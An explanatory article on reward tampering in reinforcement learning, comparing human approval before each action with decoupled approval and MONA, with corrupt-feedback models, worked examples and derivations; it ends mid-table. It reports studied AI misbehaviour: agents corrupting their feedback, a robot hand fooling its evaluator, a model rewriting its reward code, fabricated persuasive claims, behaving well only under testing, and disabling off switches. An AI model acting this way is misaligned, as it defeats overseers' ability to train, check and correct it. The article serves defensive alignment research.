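# Human approval before each action versus autonomous feedback as protection against reward tampering

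## How an agent can corrupt the signal that trains it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring what it does. In reward tampering, the agent's behaviour interferes with the scoring. It either makes the score that reaches the learning algorithm differ from the one the supervisor gave, or changes how the supervisor judges. The supervisor may be a person or a system standing in for one. Tampering is possible wherever scores come from something the agent can affect, such as a sensor, a file on the same computer or a user's opinion. One remedy is to have a human score each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Others let the agent act without waiting and arrange the feedback so that tampering brings no reward. Which remedy works depends on which score the agent can corrupt and when.

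### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*, as the world moves to its next state. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, illustrates this cycle with a rabbit on a two-by-two grid. The rabbit moves east for a reward of 0, north onto a carrot for +10, then west onto a hazardous cell for −100. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each available action in every state. Training searches for a policy that maximizes the total reward.

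That total usually gives less weight to later rewards through a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, so the agent maximises R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10. With γ = 0, only the reward for the present action counts, and training this way is called myopic optimisation. Just before the rabbit reaches the carrot, stepping north and then west is worth 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −80 at γ = 0.9, while at γ = 0 the step north is worth +10 whatever follows.

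Scores change a policy in one of two common ways. *Policy gradient* methods directly adjust the policy's parameters θ by the rule θ ← θ + α × score × ∇ log π(a | s). The last factor is the direction that makes action a more probable in state s, and α sets the step size. A positive score raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the outcome over many steps depends on whether an action scores better than its alternatives. *Q-learning* instead keeps a running estimate for each action in each state and moves it part of the way towards every new score. At γ = 0 the rule is Q ← (1 − α)Q + α × score. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Both methods use only the score they receive and have no independent measure of what it was supposed to represent.

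### Tampering and badly written rewards

Many agents earn high scores for useless behaviour without tampering with the scoring. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In the game Coast Runners, an agent steering a boat got a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. In both cases the scoring worked as the designers wrote it, so the fix is to write a better rule. The rule for the Lego task would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up.

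Improving a reward function does not help if the agent can change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer intends a reward of +1 for every diamond in the goal area and −1 for every rock. But these weights are stored on two tiles of the grid, and a weight flips its sign when the agent stands on its tile. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both weights to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. The paper also counts it as tampering when the agent falsifies the information that goes into an unchanged reward function, but not when it games a reward function that it leaves alone.

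Papers classify these behaviours differently. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), from Claude developer Anthropic, treats tampering as a more troubling form of specification gaming and compares it to hacking an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into flawed reward signals and insufficiently constrained environments, and calls the boundary between them fuzzy. Everitt and colleagues also hold that whether a behaviour counts as tampering depends on which parts of the world one regards as the reward function and what the designer assumed about them. A workable check is to imagine that the scoring rule is perfect and ask whether the behaviour would still earn extra reward, as flipping the weights would and circling the marina would not.

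Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, sharing drafts of their work on the forum LessWrong, wrote that it "typically assumes the wrong framing" to reply that the agent on the grid still maximised the reward it was given, and that every such case is therefore a design error. The word "reward" can mean the standard by which the designer judges whether the agent did the task, or the numbers that reach the learning algorithm. The two coincide in a sealed simulation. Elsewhere, the numbers pass through an environment that the agent can change, so they can stop matching the designer's standard.

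### The corrupt feedback Markov decision process

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a formal model on this distinction. Reinforcement learning theory ordinarily describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state from the present state and action alone, a reward function r and a discount factor. The *corrupt feedback* version keeps all of these but uses r only to evaluate the agent. It adds a set of possible queries, a set of possible feedback values and a corruption function c. Separately, whoever designs the agent chooses a feedback function δ, which plays the part of the supervisor. One step then runs as follows:

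1. In state s the agent takes an action a and sends the supervisor a query k.
2. The supervisor's answer is the true feedback, d = δ(s, k).
3. The action leads to the next state, s′.
4. The learning algorithm receives the observed feedback, d̃ = c(s′, k, d).

The corruption depends on s′, the state that the action has already produced, so an action can corrupt the score for a query sent at the same moment. The query can be about an action k other than the action a that the agent took. Ordinary training sets k = a, and much of what follows depends on whether that is wise.

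In the platform REALab, the corruption function takes a physical form. An agent collects apples in three-dimensional rooms with no protected reward channel. Its feedback is encoded as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing a block. The same structure is less visible when the supervisor is human. Kumar and colleagues use the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The state includes the user's state of mind, r is the user's satisfaction according to the preferences they held before any manipulation, and the corruption is the gap between those preferences and the ones the user reports. An assistant that gets its user addicted to games may make the user's wishes easier to predict and therefore to satisfy, which raises the ratings. In this model, an agent learns the same thing from a falsified score as from an altered judge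 if the observed numbers are identical.

This broad definition needs to be restricted, because a corruption function that overwrites every score with the same constant leaves nothing to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, mostly assume *additive, query-independent* corruption, d̃ = d + c(s′), where each state adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the query. A button that raises every score by the same amount is one example.

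### Approval and instantaneous reward

The designer can choose among several kinds of feedback, including *instantaneous reward*, which scores what has just happened, and *approval*, which scores how good an action is overall, including its expected later consequences. The rabbit's first step east earns an instantaneous reward of 0 because that cell has no carrot, but a supervisor who knows that the carrot lies just beyond would approve of the step. Uesato and colleagues require only that approval, δ, rank actions in the supervisor's order of preference, so if the supervisor prefers action a₁ to a₂ in state s, then δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂). Approval values need not estimate the total future reward.

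Because approval already takes the future into account, the learning algorithm can use a discount factor of 0 and favour whichever action has the highest approval now. Adding up approval over later steps would count the same consequences several times. The supervisor has to supply the foresight. Uesato and colleagues assume the supervisor knows the environment well enough that following the supervisor's approval also maximises the true return. In their experiments, the supervisor was a neural network trained beforehand with access to the true rewards. A person would find some actions much harder to score than others. For a robot, "go to that shelf" is more natural to approve than a single motor command.

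### Four routes to an undeserved score

In *same-action corruption*, an action raises the observed score given for that same action. REALab, for example, represents a score as the distance between two blocks, a base and an offset block. Each new score moves the offset block to a position measured from where the base originally stood, and the learning algorithm then reads the distance between the two. If the agent pushes the offset block before the algorithm reads the distance, the push sets its own score. The next score puts the offset block back in place, so the corruption lasts one step. Agents that Uesato and colleagues trained on approval at γ = 0 gathered apples until their path brought them close to the blocks, then picked the blocks up and carried or threw them.

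*Later-score corruption* raises observed scores at later steps. Moving the base block does this, because every later score is still measured relative to the base's old position. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect more cleanly in its Camera Dropbox environment, where an agent on a grid should push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block going in. Each block in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first pushes a block into the camera's line of sight, it can then push both blocks into the hole and be rewarded twice. Obstructing the camera earns no immediate reward, but without discounting, the reward for the second block exceeds the added step penalties if the detour takes fewer than 100 extra steps. This is also a *multi-step reward hack*, an undesired strategy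 that scores well only through two or more steps taken together.

With *query-specific corruption*, the score rises only for queries about certain actions. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises the observed feedback for queries about that same action. Kumar and colleagues mention an assistant that persuades its user to distrust sources likely to criticise it, which can be read as an example. The user might score calendar entries and travel bookings as before, but give higher marks to any proposal to filter out those sources or send another warning about them. The amount added then depends on k as well as s′, which breaks the assumption of query-independent corruption. Uesato and colleagues think that assumption is too strong for many real settings.

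*Misleading the supervisor* leaves the scoring channel intact. The agent makes a bad action look good, and the supervisor sincerely gives it a high score. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator. The algorithm received the same score the evaluator gave, so comparing true with observed feedback would have revealed no discrepancy. The true feedback was itself mistaken. Unlike in the case of the assistant that influences its user's preferences, the evaluator's standards did not change, so a better camera angle would have corrected the judgement. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the incentive to mislead remains even when each action is trained only on its own immediate score.

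A single behaviour can combine routes, as when moving the base block raises both the present score and later ones. Whether an agent takes any of these routes depends on its capability, its task and its *tampering incentive*, the push towards tampering that the training procedure creates whether or not the agent is yet able to tamper. This incentive can be present long before tampering becomes frequent. Kumar and colleagues say accidental tampering is more likely when one high-level action can set off a long chain of consequences, and when the agent's work requires it to handle the feedback apparatus, for example by talking to the supervisor. Anthropic found a language model rewriting its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls this rate low and cautions that the model had gone through an artificial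 training curriculum of a kind that may not arise naturally.

### A two-action example

The smallest case in which the incentive appears comes from an appendix to the paper by Uesato and colleagues. The agent has two actions, and each leads with certainty to a state of its own. The good action has an approval of 1 and leads to a state that leaves scores alone. The tampering action has an approval of 0 and leads to a state that adds 10 to the observed score. Under ordinary training on approval, the query is the action taken:

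| Action taken and queried | Approval (true feedback) | Added by the next state | Observed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The agent learns to tamper because tampering scores 10 and the good action scores 1. In Q-learning, the estimated value of tampering moves towards 10 and that of the good action towards 1, after which the agent nearly always tampers. A policy gradient method shifts towards tampering more gradually. If p is the probability of tampering and a single parameter sets its log-odds, the expected update to that parameter is proportional to p(1 − p)(10 − 1), or 9p(1 − p). With uncorrupted scores it would be proportional to −p(1 − p), so the corruption reverses the direction of learning and makes the update nine times as large.

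Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times from random starting estimates. Ordinary training on approval favoured the good action on at most 80% of steps in every run, with both Q-learning and policy gradients. Q-learning ended up tampering even when they started it with a lower estimate for tampering than for the good action, because the agent occasionally tried tampering while exploring and received the 10.

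The supervisor in this example correctly scores tampering below the good action every time, but the agent still learns to tamper. A score below −9 for tampering would prevent this, but the supervisor would need to recognise the tampering and know roughly how much it adds to the score. In general, the agent learns to tamper when the expected addition to the score exceeds the gap in approval, which is 1 here. An action that reached the corrupting state only one time in five, and otherwise left the score alone, would still average 2, compared with 1 for the good action. Shortening the planning horizon would not help, because the discount factor is already 0 and the corruption affects the same score that trains the action.

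Several arrangements try to break this link. In human-in-the-loop approval, a human scores each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Decoupled approval lets the agent act immediately and trains it on the score of a second action, drawn independently of the one taken. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent on each action's immediate reward plus the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent judges its simulated plans by its current reward function, so changing the function later need not benefit it. Where asking the supervisor about every action would take too long, an approval model trained to predict the supervisor's scores can provide them instead.

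## Having a human score each action before it is carried out

Human-in-the-loop approval is meant to prevent same-action corruption by having a person score each action before it can change the world. Uesato and colleagues call this impractical and describe it only to build intuition for decoupled approval. They did not test it in their experiments, so the case for it rests on reasoning about the order of events.

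### The procedure

One step of training runs as follows:

1. In state s the agent draws an action a from its policy and sends the supervisor a text description of it.
2. The supervisor gives the action an approval score, δ(s, a), and the learning algorithm records it.
3. The agent carries out the action. As an option, it does nothing if the score is too low.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy using the recorded score, with a discount factor of 0.

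For example, an assistant that manages a company's files might propose deleting last year's logs. A supervisor who knows that an audit is coming gives this a low score, and the assistant becomes less likely to propose such deletions. The score reflects the consequences the supervisor expects, because the logs have not been deleted yet. Farquhar and colleagues also base approval on expected rather than observed consequences in MONA, after finding that agents learned to exploit approval that depended on outcomes.

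In the corrupt feedback model with additive corruption, the amount added to a score is ordinarily c(s′), where s′ is the state after the action, so the action influences it. When the supervisor scores first, the amount is c(s), where s is the state before the action. Earlier actions may have corrupted that state, but c(s) is the same whatever the agent now proposes, so it cancels out when the algorithm compares two proposals. In the two-action example, the good action now scores 1 and tampering scores 0, where before they scored 1 and 10. The supervisor only needs to score tampering below the good action, and can do so without recognising it as tampering or knowing how much it would add to the score.

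This protection fails if an action can change its own score. For example, if the scores sit in an ordinary file until an overnight training run, an action carried out at noon could rewrite the score it received a minute earlier. The algorithm has to train on the score before the action runs, or store the score where the agent cannot change it.

### Scoring and refusing

A score changes what the agent is likely to propose in future, but if the human can only score, an action with a terrible score still runs and does its damage. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found that Atari-playing agents never stopped causing catastrophes when they were penalized but not blocked. Refusing an action stops it but, on its own, teaches the agent nothing, so the agent may propose the same action indefinitely.

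Refusals can also affect what an agent learns. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose actions a supervisor sometimes replaces. In one environment, the agent picks either a simulated task or a real one. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either case. If the agent picks the real task, a supervisor first tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives −3. In a separate environment, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless it disables an off switch.

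| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Disables off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | Yes |

Sarsa resembles Q-learning but values an action partly by the action that follows it. Virtual Sarsa uses the next action the policy would choose, while Empirical Sarsa uses the one carried out after any override. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward. In the first environment, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored the supervisor and kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa kept to the simulation, where nobody intervened, and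 evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well when tested but exploited the flaw outside testing. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious.

In human-in-the-loop approval, the supervisor scores each proposed action whether or not it is then carried out. If the algorithm uses only that score to update the agent on the proposal, a refusal does not affect the update, and the agent gains nothing by evading refusals. The training record must pair the score with the proposed action. If it paired a low score with the "do nothing" action that replaced a refused proposal, the agent would learn that doing nothing is bad.

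### Why later scores must not count

Scoring an action before it is carried out does not stop it from corrupting the scores of later proposals. Uesato and colleagues did not calculate this case for human-in-the-loop approval, but their two-action example extends to it. Suppose tampering adds 10 to the next score only, and the agent proposes the good action at the next step either way. Starting with the good action earns 1 now and 1 at the next step, for a discounted total of 1 + γ. Starting with tampering earns 0 now and 1 + 10 at the next step, for a discounted total of 11γ.

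| Discount factor γ | Good action first | Tampering first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 9.9 |

Tampering loses the agent 1 now and gains it 10γ, so it yields a higher discounted total than the good action when the discount factor γ exceeds 0.1. More generally, if tampering scores g less than the good action and adds b to the next score, it yields the higher total when γ > g/b. If the addition applies to every later score, as when an agent in REALab moves the base block, the gain becomes 10(γ + γ² + …) = 10γ/(1 − γ). This lowers the threshold only slightly, to 1/11, but at γ = 0.9 the gain is 90, against a loss of 1. Delaying the gain offers little protection, since at γ = 0.9 a single addition of 10 still outweighs the loss if it arrives 21 steps later.

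The arrangement therefore also needs myopic optimisation. With a discount factor of 0, the designer doesn't need to know how large the corruption could be, but a small positive discount factor would be safe only if the designer knew this. Farquhar and colleagues prove a corresponding result for MONA using *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could do better by controlling that variable directly. An ordinary agent has control incentives over all present and future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has them only over the present state and the scores for its present action.

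Myopic optimisation does not protect against query-specific corruption that persists, because the amount added no longer cancels out when proposals are compared. Suppose tampering, once carried out, adds 10 to all later scores for tampering and nothing to scores for the good action. The first proposal to tamper still scores 0. But if the action runs anyway, perhaps because the agent is exploring, the next proposal to tamper scores 10, while the good action scores 1. The algorithm then reinforces tampering in the corrupted state even at γ = 0. Refusing low-scoring proposals would protect later training as well as prevent immediate harm, because the action that creates the corruption would not run.

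### A description written by the agent

The supervisor judges a description that the agent has written. Training reinforces whatever wording gets a high score, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the supervisor. The designer can require the description to be the exact command that will run, so that the agent cannot describe one action and carry out another. The supervisor may still fail to see what the command would do.

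Paul Christiano, the AI alignment researcher whose essays introduced this arrangement, argued in 2015 in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that the incentive to manipulate the score operates when a human sees the proposed action, not when the agent carries it out. Training could still produce proposals such that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment" and perhaps compromise the scoring channel as well. Scoring first therefore limits the agent to the effects a description can have on its reader, which are far fewer than the effects an action can have on the world.

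Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to argue for its action before the supervisor scores it, but warn that this can make reward hacking within a single step more likely. The supervisor may need the explanation to understand the proposal, but then also has to judge an argument that training has shaped to win approval.

Recent evidence suggests that such training readily produces false arguments. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each model had three turns to persuade a larger model, playing the juror, to convict, and was supposed to use only the evidence provided. Its reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With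 a stubborn juror that started at 0.1, the average increase grew during training from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

A more sceptical listener made the problem worse. The smaller model gave false information in nearly all games after training against a stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training against a neutral one. Honest techniques such as appeals to logic were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones. These rates may not apply to a human supervisor, because the juror was a language model and the prosecutors were arguing for a verdict rather than for their own actions. The incentive is similar, though, because the score depends on how convincing the text is in both cases.

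Wei and colleagues also found that models became worse at recognising the same fabricated claims later in training. Asking an agent to confirm its own description is therefore a weak check. The best compromise between persuasiveness and honesty combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean demonstrations and penalties for misconduct. Applying those penalties required a judge that could compare the arguments with the evidence. Similarly, a human supervisor who approves actions needs a source of information about each proposed action other than the agent's description.

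### Approval-directed agents

Christiano set out the underlying idea in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur acts on predictions, Hugh rarely has to rate anything, and one person can oversee many agents. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action if he spent hours on the decision or used computers and assistants that would be too expensive to use each time. Human-in-the-loop approval loses these advantages because a person must actually rate every action, but the score does not depend on how well the agent predicts its supervisor.

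An action by the agent, Arthur, has to look good to the overseer, Hugh, so Christiano concludes that the weaker of their abilities limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if Arthur could find better ones. But Christiano expected mistakes in the set-up to have mild consequences. If Hugh were apathetic and rated proposals superficially, Arthur would act half-heartedly rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. This is less reassuring if the agent is trained with the ratings as its reward, because a misleading description can more easily win a high rating from an overseer who rates superficially.

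The size of the differences between Hugh's ratings also matters, not just their order, because Arthur can be unsure which action Hugh will rank highest. Christiano imagines that Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives. Hugh can instead rate driving onto an unsafe bridge very badly and penalise needless caution only slightly. With a rating of −100 for the collapse, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and Arthur stops. Hugh can also rate actions by what Arthur knew at the time.

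Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, from 2016, turns the idea into a training procedure with two learning systems, A and B. System A proposes each action. In 99% of cases, the action runs without a score. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal, and the action runs if B does not. If B does challenge it, a human operator scores A's proposal and B's challenge, each as +1 or −1, and the procedure asks A for a new action. The challenged action never runs, so it cannot corrupt its own score. But most actions run without review, so the procedure shapes what A learns while offering very little immediate protection against harmful actions. In the 2014 Arbital essay, Christiano suggested that Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if Arthur's prediction is correct. Arthur would then get into the habit of asking, which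 would help when the prediction was wrong.

The 2016 Arbital proposal lets an operator who is judging a challenged action start further approval-directed agents to look for faults in it. Those agents can themselves be challenged on every action, not just on 1% of them. Christiano names three conditions for success. The system must be able to explain its actions nearly as well as it chooses them, the operator with this help must be able to evaluate the explanations as well as the helpers could, and the system must not find ways to undermine the evaluation. The first condition is already hard to meet for physical tasks, because it is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to make it explain why a particular motor command suits the situation.

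Christiano also distinguishes attacks on the evaluation by whether the operator can recover from them. If a proposal tries to deceive the operator, another agent, B, can rebut it. B cannot help if the proposal threatens the operator, or compromises the operator's computer so that it registers approval before anyone consults B. An earlier version of the scheme passed every output through a slightly less intelligent filter before the operator saw it. Christiano dropped the filter after realising that the systems it was supposed to check might implicitly communicate with it.

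### What an overseer can understand

Even an overseer more intelligent than the agent may be unable to score the agent's actions correctly. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) calls this a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents and gives the example of an agent that solves a Sudoku puzzle but shows only part of its solution. The overseer can find other solutions, but most do not match the part shown, so the overseer cannot tell whether that part belongs to a complete solution. In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. Without a way to detect such messages, the overseer has to give the same score to pictures with and without them. Access to the agent's reasoning might help, but only if the overseer understands how the agent works.

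Christiano argued in a 2015 Arbital essay that the requirement is more modest than it may appear. If an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the overseer needs to know only which box is more likely to contain it, given what the agent knows. But the overseer does need everything the agent knows that bears on the choice, and the overseer in the Sudoku example lacks that information. Christiano left open whether a feasible review, lasting perhaps a week with help from existing AI systems, would leave people well enough informed.

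*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) examines a later form of the helped overseer, in which a model learns to maximise the approval of a human who can consult it. Since people often recognise good ideas more easily than they produce them, such a model might come up with useful ideas that no human would have had. But the training also directly rewards fooling the human, and may favour ideas that sound convincing but turn out to be useless. Developers can see that something is wrong if testing exposes these ideas quickly, but if it takes a long time, the method will look better than it is. When a human scores an action before it is carried out, even a quick test can't inform the score, so the human has to find the flaw in the proposal.

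The size of a proposed action therefore matters. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. In another Arbital essay, Christiano suggests that the overseer can be somewhat slower than the agent, perhaps taking a few days to evaluate a decision the agent made in seconds. The agent does not take actions whose benefit people cannot understand, even if those actions are good.

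Researchers also disagree about what happens when a prediction of human approval replaces the person. According to Christiano, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a system predicting approval might wrongly generalise that people approve of whatever maximises some measure of utility, and kill its users as a result. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that a system could easily learn that people do not generally endorse being killed. Ryan Carey, commenting on the same essay, accepted that actions close to typical human ones might be safe, but noted that a system searching for the highest-rated action may find extreme ones that nobody anticipated. A person who reviews every proposal and can refuse it would stop an openly lethal one before it ran, whatever the system had predicted, but this does not protect against proposals whose danger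 the person cannot see.

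## Letting the agent act while a separately drawn action is scored

Decoupled approval trains an agent on a supervisor's scores without making it wait for them. At each step the agent draws two actions from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. The learning algorithm uses the score to reinforce or discourage the action the supervisor scored, not the one the agent carried out.

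An assistant that manages a company's files might, for example, run a backup and ask for a score on deleting last year's logs. A low score makes it less likely to delete logs, although it has not deleted any. If the assistant had instead run a command that inflates its scores, the query about the logs would have received the inflated score. Over many steps, the same proportion of queries about every other action would also be inflated, so the inflation would not favor any action over the others. Uesato and colleagues, who proposed the method, proved this for additive, query-independent corruption, where the state after the action adds the same amount to the score whatever the query.

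### One step of training

The policy gradient version runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy π(· | s) and, separately, a query k from the same policy.
3. It carries out a, which leads to the next state s′.
4. The supervisor gives the query its true feedback, d = δ(s, k).
5. The learning algorithm receives the observed feedback, d̃ = c(s′, k, d).
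6. The algorithm updates the policy by θ ← θ + α × d̃ × ∇ log π(k | s).

Setting k = a in line 2 would turn this back into ordinary policy gradient training on approval, so an existing implementation needs few changes. The discount factor has to be 0 because later scores depend on the effects of a and contain no information about k, which the agent never carried out.

The two draws can coincide, and often will if the policy strongly favours one action. Redrawing the query until it differs from the action would destroy the independence that the method relies on. Suppose that a good action has an approval of 1 and the only alternative has an approval of 0, but taking the good action also raises every score by 10, perhaps by putting the supervisor in a good mood. If the query must differ from the action, the supervisor scores the good action only after the agent has taken the bad one, and gives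 it 1. The supervisor scores the bad action only after the agent has taken the good one, and gives it 10, so training would favour the bad action.

The supervisor can score a query long after the agent has left state s, using a record of that state. The agent's actions in the meantime may also affect the score, but this does no harm on average if they too are independent of the query. The designer should therefore hide pending queries from the agent, which might otherwise act differently depending on their content.

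### Why the corruption cancels out

With additive, query-independent corruption, the observed feedback is δ(s, k) + c(s′). Leaving out the step size, the expected update in state s is:

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) × ∇ log π(k | s)]

= E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) × ∇ log π(k | s)]

= E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

= E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)]

The second line splits the sum. The third relies on independence: the next state depends on a and on chance, neither of which is related to k, so the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations. The last factor in the third line is zero, because the probabilities of all queries always sum to one:

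Σ π(k | s) × ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The remainder is exactly the update that uncorrupted approval would produce. The third line fails under ordinary training because k is the action that led to s′, so when c(s′) is large, the algorithm is adjusting the probability of the action that caused it. The proof does not require a to come from the policy in training, so an older policy or a human operator could choose the actions, as long as the choice is independent of the query.

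In the two-action example, the good action has an approval of 1, and tampering has an approval of 0 and leads to a state that adds 10 to the score. If the agent tampers half the time, four combinations are equally likely:

| Action taken | Query | True feedback | Added by the next state | Observed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Good | Tampering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Good | 1 | 10 | 11 |
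| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Queries about the good action score 1 or 11, averaging 6, and queries about tampering score 0 or 10, averaging 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so the true gap of 1 remains. At any other tampering probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p, and the gap is still 1. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of tampering, its expected update is −p(1 − p), the same as with uncorrupted scores. Ordinary training on approval instead gives an expected update of +9p(1 − p).

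As in human-in-the-loop approval, the supervisor does not have to recognise tampering or know how much reward it adds. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who later co-wrote *MONA*, calls the requirement on the supervisor fairly weak in the Alignment Newsletter. When an assistant asks about rewriting the file that stores its user's satisfaction ratings, the supervisor only needs to notice that this would not help the user, and no penalty for tampering is needed.

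Uesato and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. An algorithm has *aligned update incentives* if its expected update never lowers the policy's expected approval in any state, and *aligned convergence incentives* if the policy eventually settles on the actions with the highest approval. They prove the first guarantee for policies that mix two fixed experts with an adjustable weight, which include the two-action example as a special case. The expected update shifts weight towards the expert with the higher approval, in proportion to the difference. For neural networks, they prove that the expected update is correct, but not that training ends at the best policy. They also leave open whether an agent with no incentive to tamper during training might still tamper in situations it did not meet in training.

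### Large random updates

The corruption cancels out only on average, and individual updates can be large and wrong. At p = 0.5 and ignoring the step size, the four combinations in the table change the log-odds of tampering by −0.5, 0, −5.5 and +5. These give the correct average of −0.25, but any single update is mostly noise. The variance of the update is about 13.8, compared with 0.0625 for uncorrupted scores, so the algorithm needs 221 times as many scores to estimate the average update equally well.

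Subtracting a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the average score in the current state, reduces the noise without changing the expected update. Here the average observed score is 5.5, and subtracting it lowers the variance to 6.25. Most of the remaining variance comes from whether the agent tampered on that step, which this kind of baseline can't account for.

Baselines also affect whether a policy commits too early to an action. Adding a constant to every score leaves the expected update unchanged, but if all the scores are positive, any sampled action becomes more probable, even a bad one. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour. They studied a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, matching the approvals in the two-action example, and subtracted a baseline of −1, which adds 1 to every reward. They used natural policy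 gradients, a variant that makes larger updates when it samples improbable actions. As they increased the step size, the share of 100 runs that settled on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22%. These rates do not carry over directly, because Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable convergence result for ordinary policy gradients, and their constant does not fluctuate with the agent's actions as corruption does. But an agent that tampers often while scores are unusually high faces a similar risk.

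Small steps and a baseline that tracks observed scores should therefore help. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradients can reliably reach the best policy when the baseline is the expected reward under the current policy. It also cites preliminary evidence that limiting committal behaviour may matter more than reducing variance. In decoupled approval, the baseline should include the corruption because it has to offset the scores the algorithm actually receives.

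In the two-action example, Uesato and colleagues ran the policy gradient version 100 times from random starting estimates. In 95 runs, the agent preferred the good action on more than 80% of steps. Some of the other five began with such a strong preference for tampering that the agent explored too little to unlearn it. When nearly every query is about tampering, the agent may go a long time without sending the queries about the good action that it needs to correct itself.

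They also generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and four actions each, in which corruption was usually larger than the rewards. They counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80% of the return of the agent that supplied the approval scores. The decoupled version succeeded on every task, while ordinary policy gradient training on approval succeeded on 35%. The corruption in these tasks satisfied the assumptions of the proof, so the result is evidence that noise need not prevent learning in small tasks. It is not evidence that the assumptions hold elsewhere.

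### Q-learning and the changing policy

The Q-learning version keeps an estimate for each possible query in each state and updates only the estimate for the query it sends. It usually chooses the action and the query with the highest estimates, but occasionally explores at random. In this version, drawing the action and the query independently is not enough.

At every step, a query about the good action still has the higher expected score. The trouble arises because Q-learning averages scores from different periods of training, during which the policy changes. Suppose the agent tampers 90% of the time during one half of training and 10% during the other. The expected observed scores are:

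| Period | Probability of tampering | Query about the good action | Query about tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High tampering | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
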